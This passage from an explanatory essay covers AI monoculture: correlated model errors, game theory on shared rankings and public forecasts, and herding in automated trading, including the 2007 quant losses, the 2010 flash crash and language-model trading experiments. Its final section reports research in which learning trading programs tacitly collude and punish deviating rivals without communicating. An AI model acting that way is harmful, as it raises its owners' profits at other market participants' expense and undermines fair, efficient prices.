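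| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | Small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.1 |

### Rejection by every model

Researchers studying hiring and similar decisions have examined who bears the errors. In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. The industrial equivalent would be a supplier or building site that every firm's model rejects. The effect of shared training data, described earlier, was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues found outcome homogenization in systems already in use, and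 improving the models mostly did not reduce it. The systems also had more difficulty with cases that human experts got wrong, but this explained only part of the homogenization.

Kim and colleagues used language models to simulate how similar errors affect hiring. Twenty employers each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all twenty used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers ranked at random. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got no interview, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. In a related simulation, employers as a group hired best when each used one of the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection.

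Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. Their findings are more reassuring: the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. The two results are compatible, because how often everyone rejects the same person depends heavily on how selective the decision-makers are. A country may have only a few sites suitable for an aluminium smelter, so firms choosing among them are more like Kim's employers than like a lender who approves most applicants.

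### Designs and other open-ended answers

Designing a factory layout has no single correct answer, so researchers can only measure how similar the proposals are. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 indicating a match. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

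These scores are less striking when compared with a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with scores for responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of responses that expressed different ideas about the same prompt still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but its size is unclear because nobody collected human responses for comparison.

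Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons the models produced, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. If factory designs follow this pattern, ten firms that each ask for one layout may all receive the same one, while a single firm that asks for ten at once will see more alternatives.

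AI models may standardize details more than overall approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined data-science competitions and found that AI coding assistants seemed to make code style and implementation more uniform but left contestants' broader strategies diverse. Contestants can see their scores on public data, but separate private data decides the final ranking. Where submissions were more alike, their scores collectively fell further from the public to the private data. This is only an association, but it is what one would expect if similar entries had all adapted to the same public data.

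### What makes copies of one model diverge

The simplest way to vary a model's answers is to raise its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. This does little for accuracy. In the estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, a higher temperature changed the error of a group's average by about 1 percent at most. A higher temperature also does not restore the variety of human writing. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) counted about 85,000 distinct words in a collection of human reviews. Reviews by one Llama 2 model contained about 19,000 to 34,000, depending on the sampling settings.

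When copies of a model discuss a question, they come to agree but don't become much more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate shrank the spread of answers within a group by 93 percent but hardly changed the error its members shared on each question. A firm that saw only the final consensus could easily mistake it for strong evidence.

The wording of a question can change answers a great deal. Ganesh, in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, describes how prompts with similar overall performance can still give very different individual answers. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured this effect in purchasing advice, using about 6,000 reworded questions to OpenAI and Anthropic models. It divided the number of brands that two answers shared by the number of different brands in the two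 combined. This score averaged 0.288 for trivial changes, such as "top" for "best", and 0.135 when the new wording added a requirement. Two lists of five brands with two in common would score 0.25.

Firms that ask the same model for suppliers, each in their own words, may therefore receive quite different lists. That would reduce crowding but would not make the model's errors independent. A model that overestimates how fast new suppliers can deliver may recommend different suppliers to different firms, and every firm may still receive its orders later than planned. In the work by Fortuna and Bertalanič, where some runs used a different version of the prompt, differences between runs accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation in errors.

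Further training on special data seems more promising. In the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, the specially trained forecasting model, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, made up the largest share of the best mix. A firm's own order books might have a similar effect if they were used as training data or included in the question. But none of these experiments gave each copy of a model a different firm's private records, so it is unknown how much such records would make the copies' errors differ.

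### From test questions to industrial plans

Fortuna and Bertalanič also found high correlations in free numerical estimates, so multiple-choice tests are not the only cause. Multiple-choice tests can even hide joint failures, because among dozens of models some will guess correctly. Chen found that the share of science questions every model got wrong rose when the same questions required a written answer.

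Other features of the tests probably exaggerate the problem for industry. In most of them, every model received the same question and no private information, whereas a steelmaker and a utility would supply different data and ask different questions. The hiring results are relevant to choosing sites and suppliers, where firms rank a fixed set of candidates, but have little relevance to forecasts of total demand. The effect of better models is also uncertain. They make fewer errors, but Kim and Goel both found that those errors are more alike, and a five-year demand forecast in an unprecedented buildout may be hard for any model.

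For a firm that buys forecasts from several leading models and has no record of their joint errors, a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors is a more realistic starting assumption than independence. At that correlation, any number of forecasts combined provides less information than two independent ones.

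## How a more accurate shared model can leave everyone worse off

When AI models vote on a single question, a few accurate ones can do better than a larger and more varied panel. When several firms each make their own choice, variety can matter more than accuracy. In the result by Kleinberg and Raghavan mentioned earlier, each firm gains by switching to a more accurate shared model, yet the firms as a group then choose worse. This can happen in an ordinary year, even when the shared model works as well as its vendor promised.

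In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for either firm, but the firms have only imperfect rankings. Each firm can make its own ranking independently or use a shared one that is more accurate but identical for both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on whichever ranking it uses. The model applies equally well to building sites or ore deposits, as long as only one firm can have each.

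### Two builders and three sites

Suppose two builders choose from three sites, where the best site is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The builders' rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of sites in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by φ (phi). A smaller φ means a more accurate ranking. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the reciprocal.) The chances that a ranking puts the best site first, second or third are in the ratio 1 : φ : φ². If φ is 0.5 for a builder's own judgement, these chances are 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3 percent. If φ is 0.45 for the shared model, they are 60.5, 27.2 and 12.3 percent.

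If both builders use the shared model, one of them gets the best site whenever the model ranks it first or second, which happens 87.7 percent of the time. Each builder is equally likely to get it, so each has an expected payoff of 0.439. If both use their own judgement, one of them gets the best site 88.4 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.442. The table gives a builder's expected payoff in all four cases.

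| | Other builder uses own judgement | Other builder uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| Shared model | 0.465 | 0.439 |

Each builder does better with the shared model whatever the other builder does, so adopting it is what game theory calls a dominant strategy. Both builders adopt it, and both end up with less than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver down.

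With the shared model, the first choice is right 60.5 percent of the time instead of 57.1 percent. But when the first choice is wrong, the second builder has to take the runner-up from the same list, which is the best site only 69.0 percent of the time. A second builder with a fresh ranking would pick the best site 73.0 percent of the time, even though that ranking is less accurate overall. A list with the wrong site at the top tends to be less reliable about the remaining sites.

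The loss comes from the lack of a second opinion, not from rivalry between the builders. A single planner that assigned both sites from the shared ranking would pick the same top two, so it would also include the best site 87.7 percent of the time. If the planner instead combined the shared ranking with both builders' own rankings and dropped the site least likely to be the best, it would include the best one 93 percent of the time, assuming that all orders of the sites were equally likely beforehand.

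Hedden and Raghavan call such a combination an ensemble. In their hiring simulations, firms that shared an ensemble made the best choices, firms with independent estimates came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. They doubt that ensembles are always practical, because somebody has to collect the separate opinions. That could be a serious obstacle in industry, since a firm that has bought a shared forecast may close the department that used to make its own.

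### How much more accurate the model must be

Builders do better by sharing the model if it is accurate enough. If φ for the shared model falls to 0.4, the model ranks the best site first 64.1 percent of the time, and builders who share it expect 0.449 each, more than they would expect using their own judgement. The two options break even at a φ of about 0.433, where the model ranks the best site first 61.7 percent of the time.

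A model that is only slightly better than the builders' own judgement does no harm either, because they won't both adopt it. If the model ranks the best site first less than 59.2 percent of the time, a builder whose rival uses it does better without it. Both builders therefore adopt the model and end up worse off only if that figure is between 59.2 and 61.7 percent.

The builders give up more than this narrow range suggests. In the main example, the best arrangement is for one builder to use the model and the other to rely on their own judgement, which secures the best site 89.5 percent of the time. This arrangement doesn't last, because the builder without the model expects 0.430 and could get 0.439 by switching to it. Having one independent builder improves the combined result as long as the model ranks the best site first less than about 69 percent of the time.

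### The theorem and its limits

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any accuracy of the firms' own judgement. There is always some more accurate shared ranking that is a dominant strategy for both firms, although their total would be higher if both used their own judgement. The theorem requires two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second on the same list. This means that a firm choosing second prefers a fresh list to a copy of its rival's.
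- **Preference for weaker competition.** A firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose a shared ranking starts out no more accurate than the firms' own and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better relying on its own judgement. At some level of accuracy it does equally well either way, so two firms that share the ranking each earn what a firm relying on its own judgement earns against a rival that uses the shared one. But that firm would earn more if its rival also relied on its own judgement, because competition would be weaker, so both firms would be better off without the shared ranking. If the ranking is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but both would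 still earn more if neither used it.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other kinds of error may not. For normal or Laplace errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the result only with three candidates. With fifteen candidates and Laplace errors, they found a case where copying the rival's list works better than using an equally accurate independent list. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, a copy and an independent list are equally good, so a more accurate shared ranking never hurts.

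The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing reduces the total by about 4 percent. In an example with three firms, each firm's payoff is 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. The paper also allows candidates with negative values, such as a worker who costs more than they produce, and in some of these cases sharing turns a positive total into a negative one. A factory that loses money would also have a negative value.

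*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss is limited when no candidate has negative value. If firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, and none can gain by switching, together they get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is a different person.)

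The proof starts with the candidates whom the firms would hire in that best arrangement. If at least half of their value comes from candidates already hired by firms that chose earlier, the firms as a group already have that value. Otherwise, more than half comes from candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. The firms could then expect at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

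Losing half of a buildout's value would still be a large loss. The limit also assumes that a ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. A model that systematically ranks cheap land above reliable water could violate this assumption, and if a bias is strong enough, there is no limit on the proportion of value lost.

### Many firms

With enough firms, separate evaluations select better applicants than a shared one, even when each is much less accurate. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models each firm's estimate of an applicant as the true value plus a random error. Applicants choose among the offers they receive, and all firms end up with the same cutoff. If firms evaluate applicants separately, an applicant gets a job as long as one firm's estimate is above the cutoff, so only the applicant's highest estimate matters. As the number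 of firms grows, selecting applicants by their highest estimate identifies the best ones almost perfectly. If the firms share one estimate, adding firms doesn't improve the selection.

Suppose one site is worth 0.2 more than another, and each estimate has an error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 with equal probability. With a single estimate of each site, the ranking is wrong 32 percent of the time. If ten firms independently estimate both sites, and the sites are ranked by the highest estimate each receives, the chance of a wrong ranking falls to 4.7 percent. With 25 firms, it falls to about 0.2 percent.

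This works only if extreme errors are rare enough. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg showed that the result reverses when errors have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are fairly common. The highest estimate then mostly goes to whoever was overestimated most, and with many firms the selection becomes random. A shared estimate would be better because it contains some information. Estimates that are often wrong by a factor of a hundred, like those of the small language models described earlier, could have this problem.

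The two-firm and many-firm results also assume that the firms' own judgements are independent. Hedden and Raghavan consider this implausible even for people. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. In the three-site example, if the two builders' own rankings were identical about a quarter of the time, perhaps because they sometimes hired the same consultant, they would do no better than with the shared model.

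### Ten firms at one site

The builders in the example take turns, so they never pursue the same site at once. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that choose simultaneously. All firms receive the same scores, each can interview only a limited number of applicants, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random. If ten smelting firms can each investigate one site, and the ten leading sites each have an 80 percent chance of proving suitable, the firms will build 0.8 smelters on average if they all investigate the top site, compared with 8 if each investigates a different one.

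Firms that anticipate crowding will spread out. Baek and colleagues show that when each firm can interview only a few applicants, this self-interested spreading produces almost as many hires as a central planner could arrange. But a firm has to know how crowded each option is. Even in a simplified case with two pools of applicants, a firm could need hundreds of attempts to learn this from its own results, and a steelmaker may choose a new site only a few times in a generation. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform providing the scores has to publish how many firms are pursuing each candidate.

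AI agents may also be worse than people at making different choices from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, whereas people diverged. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents built on the same model received the same warning and crowded onto one road, even though an agent that switched would have done better and they had repeated chances to learn this.

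Markets can correct some of this crowding. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI shippers agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. Rising land prices at a popular site would similarly push some smelting firms elsewhere, if their planning models took the new prices into account.

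### Too much weight on a public forecast

A shared forecast can also do harm when firms keep their own forecasts but give them too little weight. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of actors, here firms, that each want to match an unknown quantity θ (theta), such as future demand for steel. Each firm i sees a public forecast y and its own private forecast xᵢ. All the errors are independent and normally distributed. The precision of a forecast is 1 divided by the variance of its error, where α is the precision of the public forecast and β is the precision of each private one.

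Firms also want to be close to what other firms do. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give this aim, and 1 − r is the weight they give to being right. Closeness has no value for the group, because one firm's gain is another's loss, as when executives' bonuses depend on comparisons with their rivals. Each firm's best plan is then an average of the two forecasts, in which the public one has weight

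α / [α + β(1 − r)]

and the private one has the rest. If r is 0, the weights make each firm's plan as accurate as possible. A higher r shifts weight to the public forecast, since everyone has seen it and it is the best guide to what others will do.

Suppose private forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 million tonnes and the public one 20 million, so that β is 1/100 and α is 1/400. When r is 0, firms give the public forecast a weight of 20 percent, and each firm's typical error is 8.9 million tonnes. When r is 0.75, the weight rises to 50 percent and the typical error to 11.2 million, which is worse than the 10 million each firm would have had if nobody had published the forecast.

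This result attracted attention as a warning to central banks against saying too much. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model mostly supports openness. A small improvement in the public forecast can do harm only if r is above one half and the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of a private one. Publishing a forecast is worse than publishing nothing only if α is below β(2r − 1), which is always less than β. A public forecast at least as accurate as a single private one is therefore always better than none, and Svensson thought central banks easily met this standard. A good shared planning model would probably meet it too.

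Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, but added an example in which the public and private forecasts share some of their errors. With r at 0.5, they compared two possible public forecasts. One had half the error variance of the other, but part of its error also appeared in the private forecasts. In one version of the example, people who used this more accurate forecast had squared errors about 12 percent larger. Svensson argued that a different assumption about the size of the overlap was more sensible, and that publication would then help. A planning model trained on the same statistics that firms use for their own forecasts could share errors with those forecasts in this way.

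Svensson's reassurance concerns the accuracy of each firm's own plan, but an industry also depends on the total of all the plans. Morris and Shin note that only the private errors tend to cancel in that total. The table shows the effect for ten firms, with r at 0.75 and a standard deviation of 10 million tonnes for private forecasts. Each firm forecasts total demand and builds for a tenth of it.

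| Standard deviation of the public forecast | Weight on it | Typical error of one firm's plan | Typical error of the industry's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 50% | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 94% | 4.7 | 4.7 |

A public forecast twice as accurate as any private one halves the error of each firm's plan but makes the industry's total less accurate. Even with r at 0, the error of the total would be 4.0 million tonnes, more than with no public forecast. Again, this depends on the private errors being independent. If they had a correlation of 0.6, the error of the total would be 8 million tonnes with private forecasts alone, and the accurate public forecast would be a clear improvement.

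Whether firms want to resemble each other also depends on what they sell. Steelmakers with the same customers have reason to build less if their rivals build more. Morris and Shin show that firms in this position put more weight on their private information, as if r were negative. If r were −0.75, the weight on the less accurate public forecast in the table would be only 12.5 percent.

A steelmaker and a carmaker, by contrast, both gain if their plans match. In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, Angeletos and Pavan study economies where one firm's investment raises the return on everyone else's. If this effect is not too strong, more precise public information always makes the group better off, even when it makes total investment more volatile. If the effect is strong enough for optimism and pessimism to be self-fulfilling, more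 precise public information can instead help firms coordinate on investing too little.

### Which industrial choices fit

The three-site example best describes choices where one firm's gain excludes the others, such as buying land, mining rights or a supplier's entire output. Firms then have some reason to choose differently even if they share a model. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about drug discovery. Only one company can patent a compound, so companies with the same ranking have little reason to all pursue the top one.

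Total capacity is different because any number of steelmakers can expand at once, so the error that matters is the error in the sum of their plans. If the errors of the ten separate forecasts in the earlier averaging example have a correlation of 0.6, a single shared forecast does better only if its error has a standard deviation below 16 percent. If the ten errors are independent, the shared forecast's standard deviation must be below 6.3 percent.

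Firms can also all use the same production method, such as a furnace design, so nothing forces any of them to try another. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the best objection to algorithmic monoculture. They model people who arrive one after another and choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people abandon it, and nobody gathers the evidence that would show it is better. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. If each of three groups had a 20 percent chance of getting stuck on the worse option, given the same initial evidence, all three would do so only 0.8 percent of the time.

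A shared planner could avoid this by assigning a few plants to try the less favored design, much as search engines sometimes show lower-ranked results. Hedden and Raghavan note that even a small share of people who don't follow the recommendation can provide enough evidence for everyone. But a failed furnace costs far more than a poor search result, and each firm would prefer that another ran the trial.

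## Herding in automated trading

Computer programs have traded shares for decades, and exchanges record every trade, so financial markets offer some of the best evidence of what happens when many automated decision-makers act alike. Economists call it herding when many parties take the same action because they follow each other or respond alike to the same signal. Traders may copy those who acted before them. They may also hold the same positions because their models are alike, even if none watches the others. Or each sale may lower the price enough to trigger the next one.

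### Copying, common models and falling prices

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people can ignore their own information and follow the crowd, which is called an information cascade. Suppose firms decide one after another whether to invest in a new battery design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm runs a private test that is right 70 percent of the time. Each firm also sees what earlier firms decided, but not their test results.

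The first firm follows its own test. If the second firm's test contradicts the first firm's decision, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume the second firm follows its own test. Suppose the first two firms both invest. The third infers that both their tests were favorable, which outweighs a single unfavorable result, so it invests whatever its own test shows. Later firms then learn nothing about the third firm's test from its decision. The fourth firm is therefore in the same position as the third, and it and every later firm also invest.

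The chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 15.5 percent, however many firms join it. If a hundred firms instead pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

In a financial market, the price can prevent a cascade, in which traders ignore their own signals and copy earlier trades. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) uses a standard model in which an asset is worth either 0 or 100 and a dealer sets its price at the expected value, given all past trades. If the dealer knows that every trader has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, two purchases raise the price from 50 to 84.5. A third trader with an unfavorable signal values the asset at only 70, so that trader does better to sell, and the sale reveals the signal. Copying earlier trades against one's own signal can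 be profitable only if the price adjusts too little, for example because the dealer doubts that the traders are informed.

Falling prices can spread losses even if nobody is trying to learn from anyone else. Suppose that each dollar of forced sales lowers prices enough to force other traders to sell another 50 cents' worth. Each dollar of initial sales then leads to two dollars of sales in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each dollar forces another 90 cents, the total is ten dollars. At a dollar or more, the selling continues until outside buyers step in or the forced sellers have nothing left. Similar models make this worse because they can lead more traders to hold the same shares, so a fall in those shares forces more of them to sell.

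### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that used computers to choose shares suffered losses they had thought practically impossible. Some of the most consistently profitable were down 5 to 30 percent for the month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described price moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. The funds bought shares their models rated highly and sold short (borrowed and sold) about the same value of others, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them.

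Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind on more than 3,600 US shares. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It makes money when these price moves reverse and loses money when they continue, as they do during a large forced sale. Khandani and Lo also calculated the returns of a fund that borrowed to hold eight dollars of positions, long and short combined, for each dollar of its own capital. They estimated that a fund needed about this much borrowing to earn what investors expected.

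| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | With 8:1 borrowing | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The fund with 8:1 borrowing lost more than a quarter of its capital in the three days ending Thursday evening. Over the whole week, the strategy without this extra borrowing lost only 0.43 percent.

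Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on US subprime mortgages. The fund drove down the prices of the shares it sold and drove up the prices of those it bought back to close its short positions. Any other fund with similar positions lost money, though nothing had changed at the companies.

Borrowing then spread the selling. A fund with $25 million of capital, $100 million of shares and $100 million of short positions has leverage of 8:1. Wednesday's loss of 2.83 percent would cost it $2.83 million, or 11 percent of its capital. To get back to 8:1, it would have to close about $11 million of positions on each side, which would move prices further against every fund still holding the same positions. By Thursday, many funds were cutting their positions at once. When the selling stopped, prices rebounded, but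 funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery.

Several facts support this account. The market as a whole rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so investors were not selling shares in general. The rebound on Friday suggests that no bad news about the companies caused the losses. The losses were also concentrated where such funds were most active. Over the three days, the strategy lost 9.3 percent in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies and 3.5 percent in the largest tenth, where it normally offered little profit. It gained 2.5 percent in the smallest tenth, whose shares are hard to trade in bulk.

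The funds had arrived at similar portfolios without copying each other. They had found the same patterns in the same historical data, and many used standard risk models from a few vendors, such as MSCI/BARRA and Northfield. Few managers knew how crowded the field had become. As money poured into these strategies, they became less profitable. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007. A fund would have needed almost 9:1 borrowing in 2007 to earn as much as it had with 2:1 in 1998.

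The same strategy had hardly suffered in August 1998, when a Russian default caused extreme losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo think such strategies had probably attracted too little money by then for a forced sale to do much damage.

*What happened to the quants in August 2007?* offers only a tentative explanation because it was written without access to any fund's records. A follow-up with the same title used more detailed trading data and identified two bursts of forced selling, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. Daily returns had hidden the second burst, which ended at 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August, because the simulated strategy made money over the whole day.

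If this account is right, the danger was that so many funds held the same positions with borrowed money, not that their models had suddenly become bad at choosing shares. A fund that could have kept its positions until Friday would have lost little. No test of a single model's accuracy would have revealed the danger.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in just over half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

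According to the regulators, at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule works well if high volume means many willing buyers. But volume also rises when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program sold faster in that case too. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Traders who exploit price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45, buy orders for E-minis had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day.

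The exchange's safety system then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. But many individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 percent away from 2:40 prices. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified every account in the E-mini market. On the three previous days, about 15 high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, took part in about a third of all trading. But they bought to sell again soon, and as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000, or 8 percent of the 75,000 the mutual fund company wanted to sell. The market therefore had little capacity to absorb a large one-sided order, despite its heavy trading.

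The high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, which included keeping their holdings small. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

The cause remains in dispute. CME, which owns the exchange, pointed out in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was selling. It added that the market had been falling well before the order arrived. The volume percentages make the order look less significant than it was, because total volume includes all the contracts that intermediaries bought and quickly resold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, longer-term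 investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, several times what the intermediaries were willing to hold.

The data company Nanex argued that the program could not have driven the price down because it never placed orders that would execute immediately against existing bids. Other researchers cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute this way. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at one of the two regulators, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and stressed how nervous markets already were because of bad economic news from Europe. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using fake sell orders to manipulate the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash.

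On any of these accounts, the mutual fund company's program, the high-frequency traders and the traders working between markets had different aims and rules. The crash happened because each program's trades changed the prices and volumes that the others responded to, so having a variety of programs is not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

### Language models in trading experiments

Language models are much more flexible than the trading programs of 2007 and 2010. To test whether they herd, Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated an earlier experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with language models. The four models, now old, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each simulated trader saw the price and the past trades, then stated what it would do after a favorable signal and after an unfavorable one. Each signal was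 right 70 percent of the time.

In one version, the price fully reflected past trades, so traders had nothing to gain by following the crowd. The models fully followed their own signals in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In another 9 percent, the models would have made the same trade whatever the signal, always against the crowd. The figure for professionals who ignored their signals was 19 percent. The models differed widely, with Llama 3 following its signals 98 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37 percent.

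In another version, the price adjusted too little, so following the crowd was sometimes profitable. The models followed their own signals in 97 percent of decisions, compared with 51 percent for people. The models never followed the crowd, although doing so would have been profitable 37 percent of the time. People also missed most of these chances.

Some of the models' independence came from poor reasoning. In one session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 received an unfavorable signal, estimated the asset's value at 30, and chose to sell. It had ignored the past trades, which raised the expected value to 83. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in 47 percent of all decisions, though doing so would have been profitable in 82 percent. Banks would probably tune their trading models in a similar way, so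 herding may be more common in practice.

The experiment also cannot show how often models would act alike because they have the same information, since each simulated trader had its own signal. When the price adjusted too little, three of the four models always followed their signals, so if thousands of copies had read the same misleading news report, they would all have made the same wrong trade. Shared habits could have a similar effect. When Hansen and Lee used red for favorable signals and green for unfavorable ones, the models traded against their signals in a quarter of decisions, which they never did when the colors had their usual meanings.

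*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that leading language models tend to fail together at correcting wrong prices in simulated markets, and that their failures become more correlated as the models become more capable. This is consistent with the earlier finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. The models could still help stabilise the market, unless they all relied on the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one with only random traders.

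*Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models into a market with six traders and fifty rounds, and found that behavior varied widely between models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. This consistency could increase herding, because programs that act immediately on a shared forecast would trade at the same time, whereas people who hesitate or change their minds at different times spread out their trades.

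In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), agents running on the same Qwen model traded twelve crypto tokens with real money. They herded, probably in part because they shared a model, a prompt structure and a view of the market. Even so, 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents bought a token and others sold it. Each agent followed its own strategy text, which may explain some of the variety. But a single opposing trade was enough for a period to count as mixed, so buying and selling may still have been far from balanced.

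*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites research in which changing how language-model agents interact controlled herding better than changing their prompts, so instructing them to think independently may not be the best remedy. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI traders herd more when markets are under stress. This is a more serious gap, because herding would do the most harm at those times.

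### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also become alike through learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated programs that used reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which trades pay. The programs had private information about an asset. Large trades reveal such information to everyone else, so traders who have it earn more by trading cautiously, but competition normally pushes them to act before their rivals do. The programs all learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they could have in a competitive market, without any agreement or communication.

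Fair Observer describes two ways this happens. In one, the programs learn to punish any that depart from the pattern. If the price suggests that a rival has traded aggressively, the others do the same, and the rival loses its advantage.

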